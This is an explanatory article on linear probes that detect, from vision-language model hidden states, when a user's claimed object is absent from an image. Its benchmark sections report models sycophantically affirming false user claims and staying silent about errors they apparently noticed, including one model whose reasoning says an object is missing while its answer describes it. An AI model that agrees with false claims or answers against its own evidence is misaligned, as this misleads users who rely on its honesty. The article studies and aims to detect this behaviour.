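# Linear probes for detecting falsely claimed objects in vision-language model hidden states

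## How a vision-language model receives an image and a claim, and what a linear probe reads

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Users often describe the image in their questions, and sometimes they mention an object that is not there or give an object the wrong colour. The model often answers as if the description were right. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, keeping the model fixed. Here the probe uses only those numbers to predict whether the object the user mentioned is missing from the image.

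A user gives a vision-language model a photograph of an empty kitchen and asks, "What colour is the dog?" The dog is the claimed object, the object or attribute that the user's text says or presupposes is in the image. The reply "The dog is brown" would be a false affirmation, an answer that accepts a claim the image contradicts. *MMOOC* (2026), a benchmark of questions that do not fit their images, uses almost the same example, "What is the dog holding?", for a picture without a dog, and the correct reply is that the model cannot answer.

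When the model answers "brown" about a dog that isn't in the kitchen image, its activations may be the same as if the dog were there, or they may differ in a way that doesn't show in the answer. An absence signal is information in the activations that separates absent claimed objects from present ones. The probe tests for this signal.

### From the image to the first word of the answer

The image first passes through a vision encoder, a network that divides it into small squares called patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, or 4,096 vectors, and averaging neighbouring vectors then reduces the grid to 16 × 16. Each of the remaining 256 vectors covers a block of 56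 × 56 pixels, so one or two vectors might cover a small dog in a corner.

A projection then converts these vectors to the width that the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model that uses a single trained matrix for this step. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, uses a small two-layer network instead, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). The language model handles the resulting visual tokens much as it handles text. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the patch vectors enter the model's context like the embedding of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

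Some models separate the two stages less strictly. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of its vision encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A probe on layer 2 of Qwen3-VL therefore reads vectors to which the model is still adding new image features, unlike a probe on layer 2 of LLaVA.

The question becomes text tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "What", "colour", "is", "the", "dog", "?". The chat format adds a few fixed tokens after them, including a marker that opens the model's turn. The final one is called the last prompt token, and the model produces the first word of its answer from that position.

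Each layer of the language model computes a new vector for every position, using only the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. If the image comes before the question, the visual tokens' vectors therefore can't contain information about the word "dog" in the question, though the last prompt token's vector can include information from the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model's output layer turns the vector at the last prompt token into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a word, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

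The prompt's wording affects what the first word of the response indicates. After "Is there a dog in the image?" the first word is normally "yes" or "no", which answers the question directly. After "What colour is the dog?" it may be "The", as in "The dog is brown", or "There", as in "There is no dog". A probe that works on the first kind of question may not work on the second.

### Hidden states and the probe

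A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token after one layer. h(l, t) denotes the hidden state at layer l and position t. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers and that each hidden state has 4,096 entries. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so one image and twenty text tokens (276 tokens in total) produce 276 × 34 = 9,384 hidden states. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B and layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B both have a relative depth of 0.5.

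A probe usually takes the hidden state from one chosen layer and position and computes

p(absent) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a number that shifts the threshold. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose h had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid turns that into a probability of 0.82 that the claimed object is absent.

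To fit the probe, researchers run the model on many pairs of image and text, save the hidden states, and label each pair y = 1 if the claimed object is absent and y = 0 if it is present. They then choose w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average over all pairs of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. When an object is absent, the loss is 4.6 if the probe gives absence a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. However, a probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly separate a few hundred training examples even if their labels are random, so it should be judged only on held-out examples.

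What the probe detects depends on its labels. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, fitted the same formula to text-only conversations, where the label recorded whether the model gave up a correct answer after the user objected. On Gemma-3-4B, their probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy at layer 15, a relative depth of 0.44. There is no reason to expect that probe to detect falsely claimed objects.

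A simpler variant skips the fitting and sets w to the mean hidden state of the absent cases minus that of the present cases, with b chosen so that the threshold falls halfway between the two means. This difference-of-means direction is less prone to overfitting a small training set, but it ignores how much each entry varies within each group. An entry that differs between the groups on average gets its full weight even if it varies widely within each, whereas a logistic probe would learn to give it less weight.

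A probe's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right at a fixed threshold, depends on the mix of cases. If nine in ten claimed objects are present, a probe that always answers "present" is 90 percent accurate. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random absent object (the positive case) above a random present one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

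Suppose three absent objects get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three present ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three present scores, while 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two of them. The absent object therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is four out of six, or 67 percent. Halving all six scores leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged, but every score is now below 0.5 and accuracy drops to 50 percent. A high AUROC shows that the probe ranks cases well, but it does not provide a usable threshold.

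### Where the method comes from

Linear probes are older than vision-language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio placed them at many points in image classifiers and found that probes on deeper layers were more accurate. In a network called ResNet-50, the error in naming an image's category fell from 94 percent after the first block of layers to 31 percent after the sixteenth. In 2022 and 2023, Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Marks and Tegmark trained classifiers on the hidden states of text-only language models to separate true statements from false ones. The work on images built on that research.

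One of Alain and Bengio's arguments still governs how to read a probe. Processing cannot add information about the input, so the deep layers of their classifiers held no more about the picture than the early ones did. The form had changed. Their illustration is a lion: the raw bytes of a photograph hold at least as much as the visible picture, but nobody could read them in time to run. A probe that fails at some layer therefore shows only that no weighted sum recovers the answer there, and the information may still be present in another form. (In a language model a single position can also gain information with depth, because it keeps drawing on other positions.)

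Researchers often use the logit lens alongside probes. It passes a middle layer's hidden state through the model's output layer, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training, and it shows which words that hidden state already makes most likely.

Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run of the model with those from another run, such as one in which the model rejected the false claim. If the answer changes, the replaced hidden states influenced it, which a probe alone cannot establish.

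### POPE and the yes/no question

The best-known source of questions about absent objects is POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built from 500 annotated photographs. ("Probing" here means only asking.) Each photograph comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come in three grades of difficulty:

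- Random: any object that the image does not contain.
- Popular: the objects most frequent in the whole dataset, among those missing from this image.
- Adversarial: the objects that most often appear together with what the image does contain, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop and no keyboard.

A larger version covers three image datasets and 27,000 questions, as *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes.

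The 2023 scores are outdated, but they show how the grade of absence can affect a model's score. InstructBLIP, the best model in the test, scored 89 percent on random absences, 81 on popular ones and 74 on adversarial ones. LLaVA scored close to 50 percent on all three because it answered "yes" to at least 95 percent of the questions.

That habit persisted in some later models. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) gave models plainly false statements about images and asked for TRUE or FALSE. LLaVA-1.5 answered TRUE 78 percent of the time and Qwen-VL-chat 75 percent. On a separate set of spatial statements, swapping "left" for "right" changed LLaVA-1.5's answer in about 1 case in 100. Much of this agreement looks like a general preference for answering TRUE that depends little on the claim.

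### How often current models accept a false claim

POPE questions ask whether an object is in the image. To respond correctly to "What colour is the dog?" when there is no dog, a model has to detect that the question assumes an absent object. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) also draws this distinction. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in model performance between the two kinds of question. For each of 258 photographs, they chose an object that was present and a similar one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. They asked whether each was in the image, then asked a question that assumed the absent one was there, such as "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" A control question assumed the presence of an absent object that resembled nothing in particular. The table gives the percentage of correct responses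 for five of the ten models they tested, without explicit reasoning.

| Model | Present object, yes/no | Look-alike absent object, yes/no | Ordinary absent object, presupposed | Look-alike absent object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99 | 80 | 94 | 75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98 | 81 | 81 | 58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 98 | 76 | 86 | 47 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99 | 67 | 60 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97 | 63 | 19 | 2 |

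Across all runs, including five with explicit reasoning, average accuracy on look-alikes fell from 77.8 percent on the direct question to 43.5 percent when the question presupposed the object. The models with reasoning switched on did worse than the same models without it. More than two thirds of their errors on the presupposing question were on images where the same model had correctly answered "no" to the direct one. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the image contained no license plate, then answered that the license plate was to the right of the street sign. In cases like these, it is reasonable to look in the hidden states for a signal that the object is absent, even though the answer is false.

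Other errors give less reason to expect that a probe can detect an object's absence. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited an expected part, such as an aeroplane's engines, out of 118 images and asked whether the part was visible. The question was neutral and no user pressed for a particular answer, yet ten models correctly answered "not visible" only 44 to 75 percent of the time. On the unedited images, they found the part in at least 93 percent of cases. If a model fills in the missing part from expectation at an early stage, there may be no absence signal left for a probe to find.

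Politeness may also keep a model from correcting an error it has detected. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user repeat the same wrong description over seven turns, such as calling a train a bus. Across 20 models, the responses corrected about 56 percent of wrong identities, 41 percent of wrong attributes and 15 percent of wrong locations. GPT-5 corrected 8 percent of the false descriptions overall, while the older GPT-4o corrected 48 percent. This difference probably reflects a tendency in GPT-5 to answer the question without mentioning the error, rather than worse vision. Ma and colleagues warn that a missing correction need not mean that the model failed to detect the error.

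*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of a flat assertion. It repeated questions that a model had answered correctly, this time with a user's wrong answer attached. When the user simply stated the wrong answer, between 31 percent (Gemini 3 Flash) and 79 percent (GPT-5.4 Mini) of the models' answers changed to match it. Expressions of strong conviction changed fewer answers in all five models. The questions concerned clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and social stereotypes, so the rates could be quite different for a false claim that an image contains a dog.

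None of these tests includes a model newer than about spring 2026. Training a probe requires access to a model's hidden states, which outside researchers have only for models with published weights, such as Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA. They therefore cannot train probes on many of the tested models, including GPT-5.

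## Training data: what is labelled, and how to rule out shortcuts

The training label for an absence probe records whether the claimed object is absent from the image. This label is easy to confuse with labels for whether the model's answer is wrong, whether the model agrees with the user, or whether the image is blank. A probe can predict any of those three very accurately and still be no help in detecting whether the claimed object is absent.

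### Absence, error and agreement

Each claim has four possible outcomes:

| | Model affirms the object | Model denies the object |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | Correct acceptance | Missed object |
| Object absent | False affirmation | Correct rejection |

A probe for absence is trained to separate the bottom row of the table from the top row, and a probe for agreement is trained to separate the left column from the right. A probe for wrong answers is trained to separate false affirmations and missed objects from the two kinds of correct answer. The blank-image label is not in the table because it distinguishes runs on a real photograph from runs on a black rectangle, whatever object the question mentions.

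How much the labels overlap depends on the model's behaviour. If a model answered every question correctly, it would deny exactly the absent objects, and a probe that only detected the coming "no" would look like a perfect absence probe. If it affirmed every claim, "absent" and "wrong" would be the same label. Real models fall in between. Suppose a model affirms 95 of 100 present objects and 40 of 100 absent ones. A probe that only predicts the model's answer would correctly classify objects as present or absent in 95 + 60 = 155 of 200 cases, or 77.5 percent, but it couldn't tell present from absent objects among the 135 affirmed claims. To find an absence signal that the answer doesn't show, researchers have to compare false affirmations with correct ones.

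The same problem arises in work on sycophancy in text-only models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly without a suggested answer, then added a user's belief, either right or wrong. They called accepting a right belief genuine agreement and accepting a wrong one sycophantic agreement. In Qwen3-30B, difference-of-means directions for these behaviours reached an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, where they mostly separated agreement from disagreement. They separated the two kinds of agreement only in layers 20 to 30, with an AUROC above 0.97. A researcher who looked only at layer 10 could have mistaken an agreement detector for a sycophancy detector.

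Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused these data to train probes on Llama-3.1-8B. In each example a professor states a belief, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the probe reads the assistant's reply. Positive cases are replies that accept a false belief, and negative cases are truthful replies, 29 percent of which agree with a professor who was right. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on the topics it was trained on and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was not in its training data.

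A probe that detected only agreement would score every sycophantic reply above the 71 percent of negatives that disagree and tie with the other 29 percent, giving an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, 0.879 is hardly better. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut. They could do so by computing the AUROC on sycophantic and honest agreements only, which for images corresponds to the left column of the table.

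### Questions, presuppositions and assertions

When a photo contains no dog, a user can ask neutrally whether there is one, presuppose one ("What colour is the dog?") or assert one ("There is a dog in this photo, so write a caption about it"). The absence label is the same in all three cases, but the agreement label differs because a wrong "yes" to the neutral question doesn't agree with any view the user has expressed. POPE questions are neutral, so a probe trained on them has no examples of a model agreeing with a user who is wrong.

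The prompt also changes what counts as affirming. A "yes" or "no" is clear enough, but answers to open questions can be harder to label. If the prompt is "What colour is the dog?", "brown" affirms the dog, "I can't see a dog" denies it, and "The kitchen is mostly white" does neither. A person or another model has to read the responses, and someone has to decide what to do with the unclear ones. The prompt wording must be the same for present and absent objects. If a dataset used assertions for absent objects and plain questions for present ones, a probe could get every label right by detecting the type of sentence.

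Some mentions of an object don't claim that it is in the picture. For example, "Is this bench wide enough for three people?" does not imply that people are present. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) collected 25,497 object mentions from captions written by five vision-language models. It separated real claims from four kinds of mention that don't assert the object's presence: hedges ("possibly a remote control"), depictions ("a painting of a ship"), purposes ("a bench for people to sit on") and negations ("no cars are visible").

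They then tested twelve detectors of false objects, each with its threshold set to flag 10 percent of the objects that captions correctly claimed. The detectors flagged between 14 and 80 percent of the mentions that asserted nothing. On LLaVA-1.5, retraining with about 100 such mentions added as negative examples lowered the trained detectors' rate to between 4 and 6 percent. The four newer models needed five to ten times as many, and their detectors then missed more of the real errors.

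These false alarms were more common when the object was absent. On the newer models, a probe on middle-layer hidden states flagged 73 to 83 percent of hedged mentions of absent objects, and 43 to 47 percent of hedged mentions of present ones. So the probe responded partly to absence itself, although a probe without image input picked up some of the same difference from the captions' wording. For a user's prompt, labels should cover what the sentence commits the user to, not every noun in it.

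### Crossing images with claims

Even a correct absence label can be predictable from the object's name. In POPE's random version, the objects in "yes" questions come from what the photographs contain, so common objects dominate. The absent objects are drawn at random from the rest of the 80 categories, so rare ones appear often.

Suppose every photograph contains four of the 80 categories and has three questions about present objects and three about absent ones. A category in half of the photographs then appears in a "yes" question for about 37.5 percent of them (0.5 × 3/4) and in a "no" question for about 2 percent (0.5 × 3/76). Guessing "present" whenever a question names that category would be right 95 percent of the time. For a category in one photograph out of a hundred, guessing "absent" would be right 84 percent of the time. A probe could therefore do well on such a set by learning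 which categories are common, such as people, and which are rare, such as toasters.

Crossed pairs remove this cue. Image A shows a kitchen with a dog, and image B shows the same kitchen with a cat. Claim a is that there is a dog, and claim b is that there is a cat. Researchers run the model on all four combinations, two of which match and two of which don't. Now take any score that adds a number for the image to a number for the claim, u(image) + v(claim). Its totals are

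matched: [u(A) + v(a)] + [u(B) + v(b)]

mismatched: [u(A) + v(b)] + [u(B) + v(a)]

The same four terms appear in both lines, so the totals are equal and the score cannot rank both mismatched cases above both matched ones. Its AUROC within the four cases is exactly 0.5. Replacing claim a with claim b changes the score by v(b) − v(a) for both images, which is the right direction for one image and the wrong direction for the other. The same holds for swapping the images.

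Accuracy is less reliable than AUROC on crossed pairs. Let u be 0 for image A and 1 for image B, let v be 0 for claim a and 1 for claim b, and suppose the probe's score is u + v. The matched cases then score 0 and 2, and both mismatched cases score 1. If scores above 0.5 are classified as mismatches, three of the four cases are classified correctly. A probe can therefore reach 75 percent accuracy without comparing image and claim. It is better to report the AUROC within each set of four, or the share of sets in which the probe gets all four right.

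A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it cannot itself compare the image with the claim. If the hidden state h were just an image vector plus a claim vector, the probe's score w·h would be an image score plus a claim score, and it would fail on crossed pairs. A linear probe that succeeds on them must be using a feature that depends on the image and claim together, which the model computed before the probe's layer.

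Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, demonstrated the limit on artificial data, where the label depended on whether an "image" vector and a "text" vector pointed in broadly the same direction. A linear classifier on the two inputs got 52.8 percent right, and a small neural network got 99.0 percent. They also devised a way to measure how much of a classifier's performance is additive when a dataset has no crossed pairs. It runs the classifier on every image with every text, then replaces the score for each real pair with

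average score of its text over all images + average score of its image over all texts − overall average.

With this replacement, the neural network's score fell to 53.8 percent. The older image-and-text model LXMERT fell from 70.3 to 40.5 percent on VQA 2.0, a set of visual questions balanced to prevent guessing from the text. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4 percent, so guessing still worked fairly often even on the balanced set. The same calculation works on a probe's scores, though pairing 500 images with 500 claims would take 250,000 runs of the model.

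Crossing images and claims doesn't rule out every shortcut. If image A is a kitchen, image B is a street, and the claims concern a fridge and a bus, a probe can classify all four image-claim pairs correctly by matching objects to the kind of scene, without any information about whether a fridge is visible. The two images should therefore be as alike as possible. Guo and colleagues' edited photographs of an aeroplane with and without its engines come close to this, as do the image pairs in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025), which differ in a single subject, verb or object.

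Balancing the object names still leaves a possible shortcut if each image appears with only one label. The test set in *DASH* (2025) has 70 objects, each with equal numbers of images that contain it and images that don't, and two people checked every image labelled as not containing the object. The name alone therefore doesn't predict the label. But the images with the object came from the photo site Flickr, and those without it came from a search for pictures that fool models, so a probe might learn to tell the two collections apart.

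### Checks on the trained probe

The easiest way to check for shortcuts in the wording is to train a classifier on the text alone. On properly crossed pairs, it should be right half of the time, and anything better means that the wording helps predict the label. Hsu and colleagues included a probe on a language model that received the captions without the images. On the four newer models, this probe separated false objects from correctly named ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. The word's position in the caption alone gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.72, because models tend to name false objects late. When they compared only mentions at similar positions, their hidden-state probes still had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, but some attention-based detectors fell to chance.

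An object's position in a caption can reverse a result. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, measured LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image as it named objects in 5,000 captions. Attention was higher on average for correct objects than for false ones, because correct objects tended to come earlier and attention to the image drops as a caption goes on. At most individual positions, attention was as high or higher for false objects. More than 84 percent of the objects were correct, so a classifier could reach that accuracy by labelling every object as correct. Zohrabi and colleagues balanced correct and false objects within each combination of position and repetition before training their detector. For claims in a user's prompt, it is simpler to keep the object's word in the same position every time.

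The reverse check keeps the image and removes the text. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained on an object's visual tokens to predict whether a query placed before the image referred to that object. Accuracy was near 50 percent in the earliest layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the prompt was empty or only described objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, so the probe was not relying on how the objects looked.

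A separate image-text matcher, such as CLIP, helps check whether the probe relies on scene cues. CLIP is trained to score how well a caption fits an image, and LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP. If CLIP's scores rank the cases as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the language model has added anything.

A probe trained on shuffled labels should perform at chance on new cases. If it doesn't, there is a fault in the procedure. Passing this test is not evidence against shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the label.

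If the data is split at random, a probe can succeed by recognising scenes from training. POPE, for example, asks six questions about each photograph, and a random split would put some of them in training and others in the test. The standard remedy is to divide the data into parts called folds, test on each fold in turn, and keep everything that shares an image in the same fold. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) did this with 355 pairs of images in its study of hazards at construction sites. Medical studies group cases in a similar way, as *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026) did for chest X-rays with true and false reports. With crossed pairs, all four combinations belong in one fold.

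Splitting the data by image still lets the same object categories appear in both training and testing. A probe might learn eighty separate rules, one for each category, rather than a general sign that an object is absent. To check for this, researchers can leave some categories out of training and test the probe on them. Users can mention any object, so a probe that works only for the categories in its training set would have little practical use.

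A probe can also learn to detect things that often appear with an object, such as a leash or a food bowl in photographs of dogs. In a widely used set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) already have a drain in the chest, and a probe might detect the drain instead. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports repeating the test on cleaner labels from another source. The probes still worked, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85 in three models.

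Finally, the labels may be wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck POPE's 500 photographs. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3 percent were wrong and another 13.8 percent were unclear, compared with 1.7 and 4.3 percent of the "no" labels. Typical errors were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. Cases like these, where the named object is absent but a similar one is present, are probably the most useful for testing a probe, and POPE labels the absent object as present. A perfect absence detector would score at most 94.5 percent on the original labels, because an average of 5.5 percent are wrong (9.3 percent of "yes" and 1.7 percent of "no"). A probe that scored 99 percent would have to be reproducing the annotators' mistakes, which is a good reason to look for a shortcut.

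### Opposite labels for the same image

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these ideas to a different label. Models often answer a question about an image even when no image is attached, which the paper calls a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues wanted to know whether something similar happens when an image is attached, and whether a probe can detect it.

The labels come from running each question with and without its image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, the response with the image was labelled mirage-like. If the model responded without the image that it could not answer, the response with the image was labelled non-mirage. Cases where the model answered both times but differently were dropped, since the change could reflect real use of the image or just another guess. The labels are therefore indirect and don't record whether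 any object is absent.

To make shortcuts harder to use, they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. When one version of a question got a mirage label and another did not, they kept one such pair per question. The two cases in a pair have the same image, nearly the same wording and opposite labels, so the image alone cannot predict the label. The text still could, because each text appears with only one image. They therefore also trained a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that uses only the words and word pairs in the response.

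The questions came from VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans, and from two sets of expert exam questions, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. The probes read activations averaged over many tokens, mostly from the finished response, so they would not work as a warning before the model answers. The plain probe used activations from the run with the image, while the difference probe used those activations minus the ones from the run without it. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of probes trained on the pairs from all three sets. Guessing would give 50%.

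| What the classifier used | Ovis2.5-2B, plain | Ovis2.5-2B, difference | Qwen3-VL-32B, plain | Qwen3-VL-32B, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 72 | 92 | 61 | 77 |
| Feed-forward outputs | 72 | 89 | 60 | 82 |
| Attention outputs | 74 | 85 | 64 | 82 |
| Words of the response | 65 | – | 52 | – |

The plain probes beat the word classifier by roughly 7 to 12 points, which is some evidence of a modest signal beyond the wording. Each test used at most 100 examples, and the figure for attention is the best result among all heads and layers, which favours lucky results. On MedXpertQA with Ovis, the word classifier scored 67 percent and the probe on feed-forward outputs scored 63, although Ben-Levi and colleagues write that the plain probe always beats the word classifier on pairs. That comparison used only 18 training examples.

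The difference probe's higher scores need more caution because the probe may be detecting refusals in the run without the image. The probe uses that run, which also helps decide the label, since a refusal there makes the case non-mirage.

The pairs were necessary because, without them, a classifier based on word counts predicted the labels better than probes did. When Ben-Levi and colleagues used all the labelled responses, the word classifier reached 76 percent for Ovis and 73 percent for Qwen, while plain probes on hidden states reached 71 and 59 percent. Without the word classifier for comparison, the 71 percent would have looked like a finding about the model's internal processing.

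They also noticed that the probes did best on VQA-RAD, scoring 75 percent for Ovis and 72 percent for Qwen on hidden states. They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one where the model works from the text alone and another where it forms false visual content. VQA-RAD questions contain few clues to the answer, so their mirages would mostly be of the visual kind. They say this is a guess. Training only on exam questions that seemed to need an image did not help, and accuracy stayed at about 58 percent.

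### What a blank image can show

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested nine models on 1,000 questions, once with the original photograph and once with a black image of the same size. They trained a probe on the last text token to tell the two runs apart. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) reached at least 0.99 in every model, and in eight of them it was at least 0.996 from the first layer on. Yet when shown the black image, Qwen3-VL-32B made up an answer to only 1.1 percent of the questions, while Molmo2-4B did so for 99.4 percent.

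The probe's score on the ninth model, Llama-3.2-11B, started at 0.19 and reached 1.00 by layer 4. This model takes in the image through special layers, and before the first of those its hidden states should be identical for the photograph and the black image. The score far below 0.5 therefore probably comes from how the data were split. If a question is in the training set with the label "photograph", the probe will tend to give the same label to the black-image version in the test set, where that label is always wrong.

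Hong and Quan ran two good controls. Replacing the black image with random noise gave the same high accuracy, so darkness alone doesn't explain the result. With random labels, the probes for three models averaged 0.48 to 0.49, and no layer exceeded 0.53. The result is solid, but the label is very easy to predict. A black image changes all the visual tokens, and does so identically for every question. The label depends on the image alone, so a probe can predict it with a score of the form u(image), without using the claim. A missing dog may affect one or two of 256 visual tokens, and whether anything is missing depends on what the user said. A model could therefore pass the blank-image test perfectly and have no absence signal for a dog. Hong and Quan conclude only that the hidden states register the missing image.

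Their paper also shows how much can depend on a labelling rule. It calls a case "visual sycophancy" when the black image makes statements such as "The image is completely black" much more probable and clearly changes the model's output probabilities, but the model still invents an answer. No user pressure is involved. Earlier versions put the share of these cases at 75.9 percent, which the current version revises to 28.1 percent without any new experiments.

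The old rule compared the probability of the model's own response with that of a fixed refusal sentence, and counted the case as sycophancy if the model's response was more probable. But a model's own response is nearly always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when the response is a refusal, so the rule mislabelled 4,299 refusals as sycophancy. For Qwen3-VL-32B, it gave a sycophancy share of 98.9 percent, although the model had invented answers to only 1.1 percent of the questions. The corrected rule uses a judge model's classification of each response and gives a share of 0.9 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B.

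In another condition, which comes much closer to a false claim, Hong and Quan replaced the photograph with an unrelated one that contained none of the objects in the question. The models then asserted objects that weren't there in 9.7 percent (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) to 54.2 percent (Pixtral-12B) of cases. Hong and Quan report no probe for this condition.

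## Which token positions and layers carry the signal

A probe for absent objects reads the hidden state after a chosen layer, either at one position or averaged over several. Some positions cannot hold an absence signal because the attention mask limits which tokens each token can draw on.

### What the attention mask rules out

In each layer, the vector at position i takes in information from other positions through attention. The share it takes from position j is

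share(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)), summed over all positions k,

where the score s(i, j) depends on the vectors at both positions. Most language models use a causal mask, which sets s(i, j) to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, so that the share is exactly zero. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Visual tokens at the start of a prompt therefore have the same hidden states whatever the user writes after them. *Encoded but Unused* (2026), a study of why vision-language models make errors, makes this point about its own readings of visual tokens, which depend only on the image.

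In crossed pairs, an image's visual tokens are identical under both claims, so any probe on them, linear or not, gives both claims the same score and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Such a probe can detect that a kitchen contains a cat, but not that a later claim about a dog is false.

The model can first compare the claim with the image at the claimed word. In "What colour is the dog?", the token "dog" is the first with access to both the image and the name of the object. If the tokenizer splits a name into pieces, the model can't make the comparison until the last piece. For an attribute, it can't do so until the word that completes the claim, which is "car" in "the red car" and "red" in "the car is red". Any later token can also carry the result.

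Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured the effect of the mask in Qwen3-VL by comparing the visual tokens' hidden states with those from the image alone. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91. They attribute the shortfall from 1 to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the image. With the question before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

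### Prompts and models that are exceptions

Putting the text first is therefore one way to make visual tokens depend on the claim. This order can occur in ordinary conversation, when a user describes a photograph in one message and attaches it to the next. It usually makes the answers worse. Abhinandan and colleagues tested both orders on NaturalBench, which asks the same two questions about each of two images and counts the group as correct only if all four answers are right. Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.1 percent of groups right with the image first and 27.0 percent with the question first. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to every question when the question came first, which cut its accuracy on POPE from 87.1 to 50.0 percent. Gemma-3-27B performed about the same in either order. A probe trained on one order may well fail on the other.

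PaliGemma, a small model from Google, is an exception. According to *PaliGemma* (2024), its image and prompt tokens all attend to one another, and only the answer uses causal attention. The image tokens could therefore contain the result of comparing the image with the claim. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) proposes a similar change for other models, letting image tokens attend to the text that follows. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) proposes a more limited change, letting image tokens attend to one another in both directions. These tokens still cannot attend to the prompt, so the argument about crossed pairs holds for that design.

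In Llama-3.2-Vision, the image vectors are not part of the text sequence. Cross-attention layers placed between the self-attention layers let text tokens attend to the vision encoder's output, which the text cannot change. The model therefore has to compare a claimed object with the image at the text positions, at or after the first cross-attention layer.

### Looking up an object in the visual tokens

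Visual tokens are still useful if the researcher supplies the claim separately. Ko, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGate*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers and 576 visual tokens per image. They ran the model on each image without a prompt and computed, for every object word c,

evidence(c) = the highest probability of c at any visual token in layers 22 to 32.

To check a claim about a dog, one would look up the evidence for "dog". This score can succeed on crossed pairs because the claim determines which word to look up, so the comparison happens outside the model.

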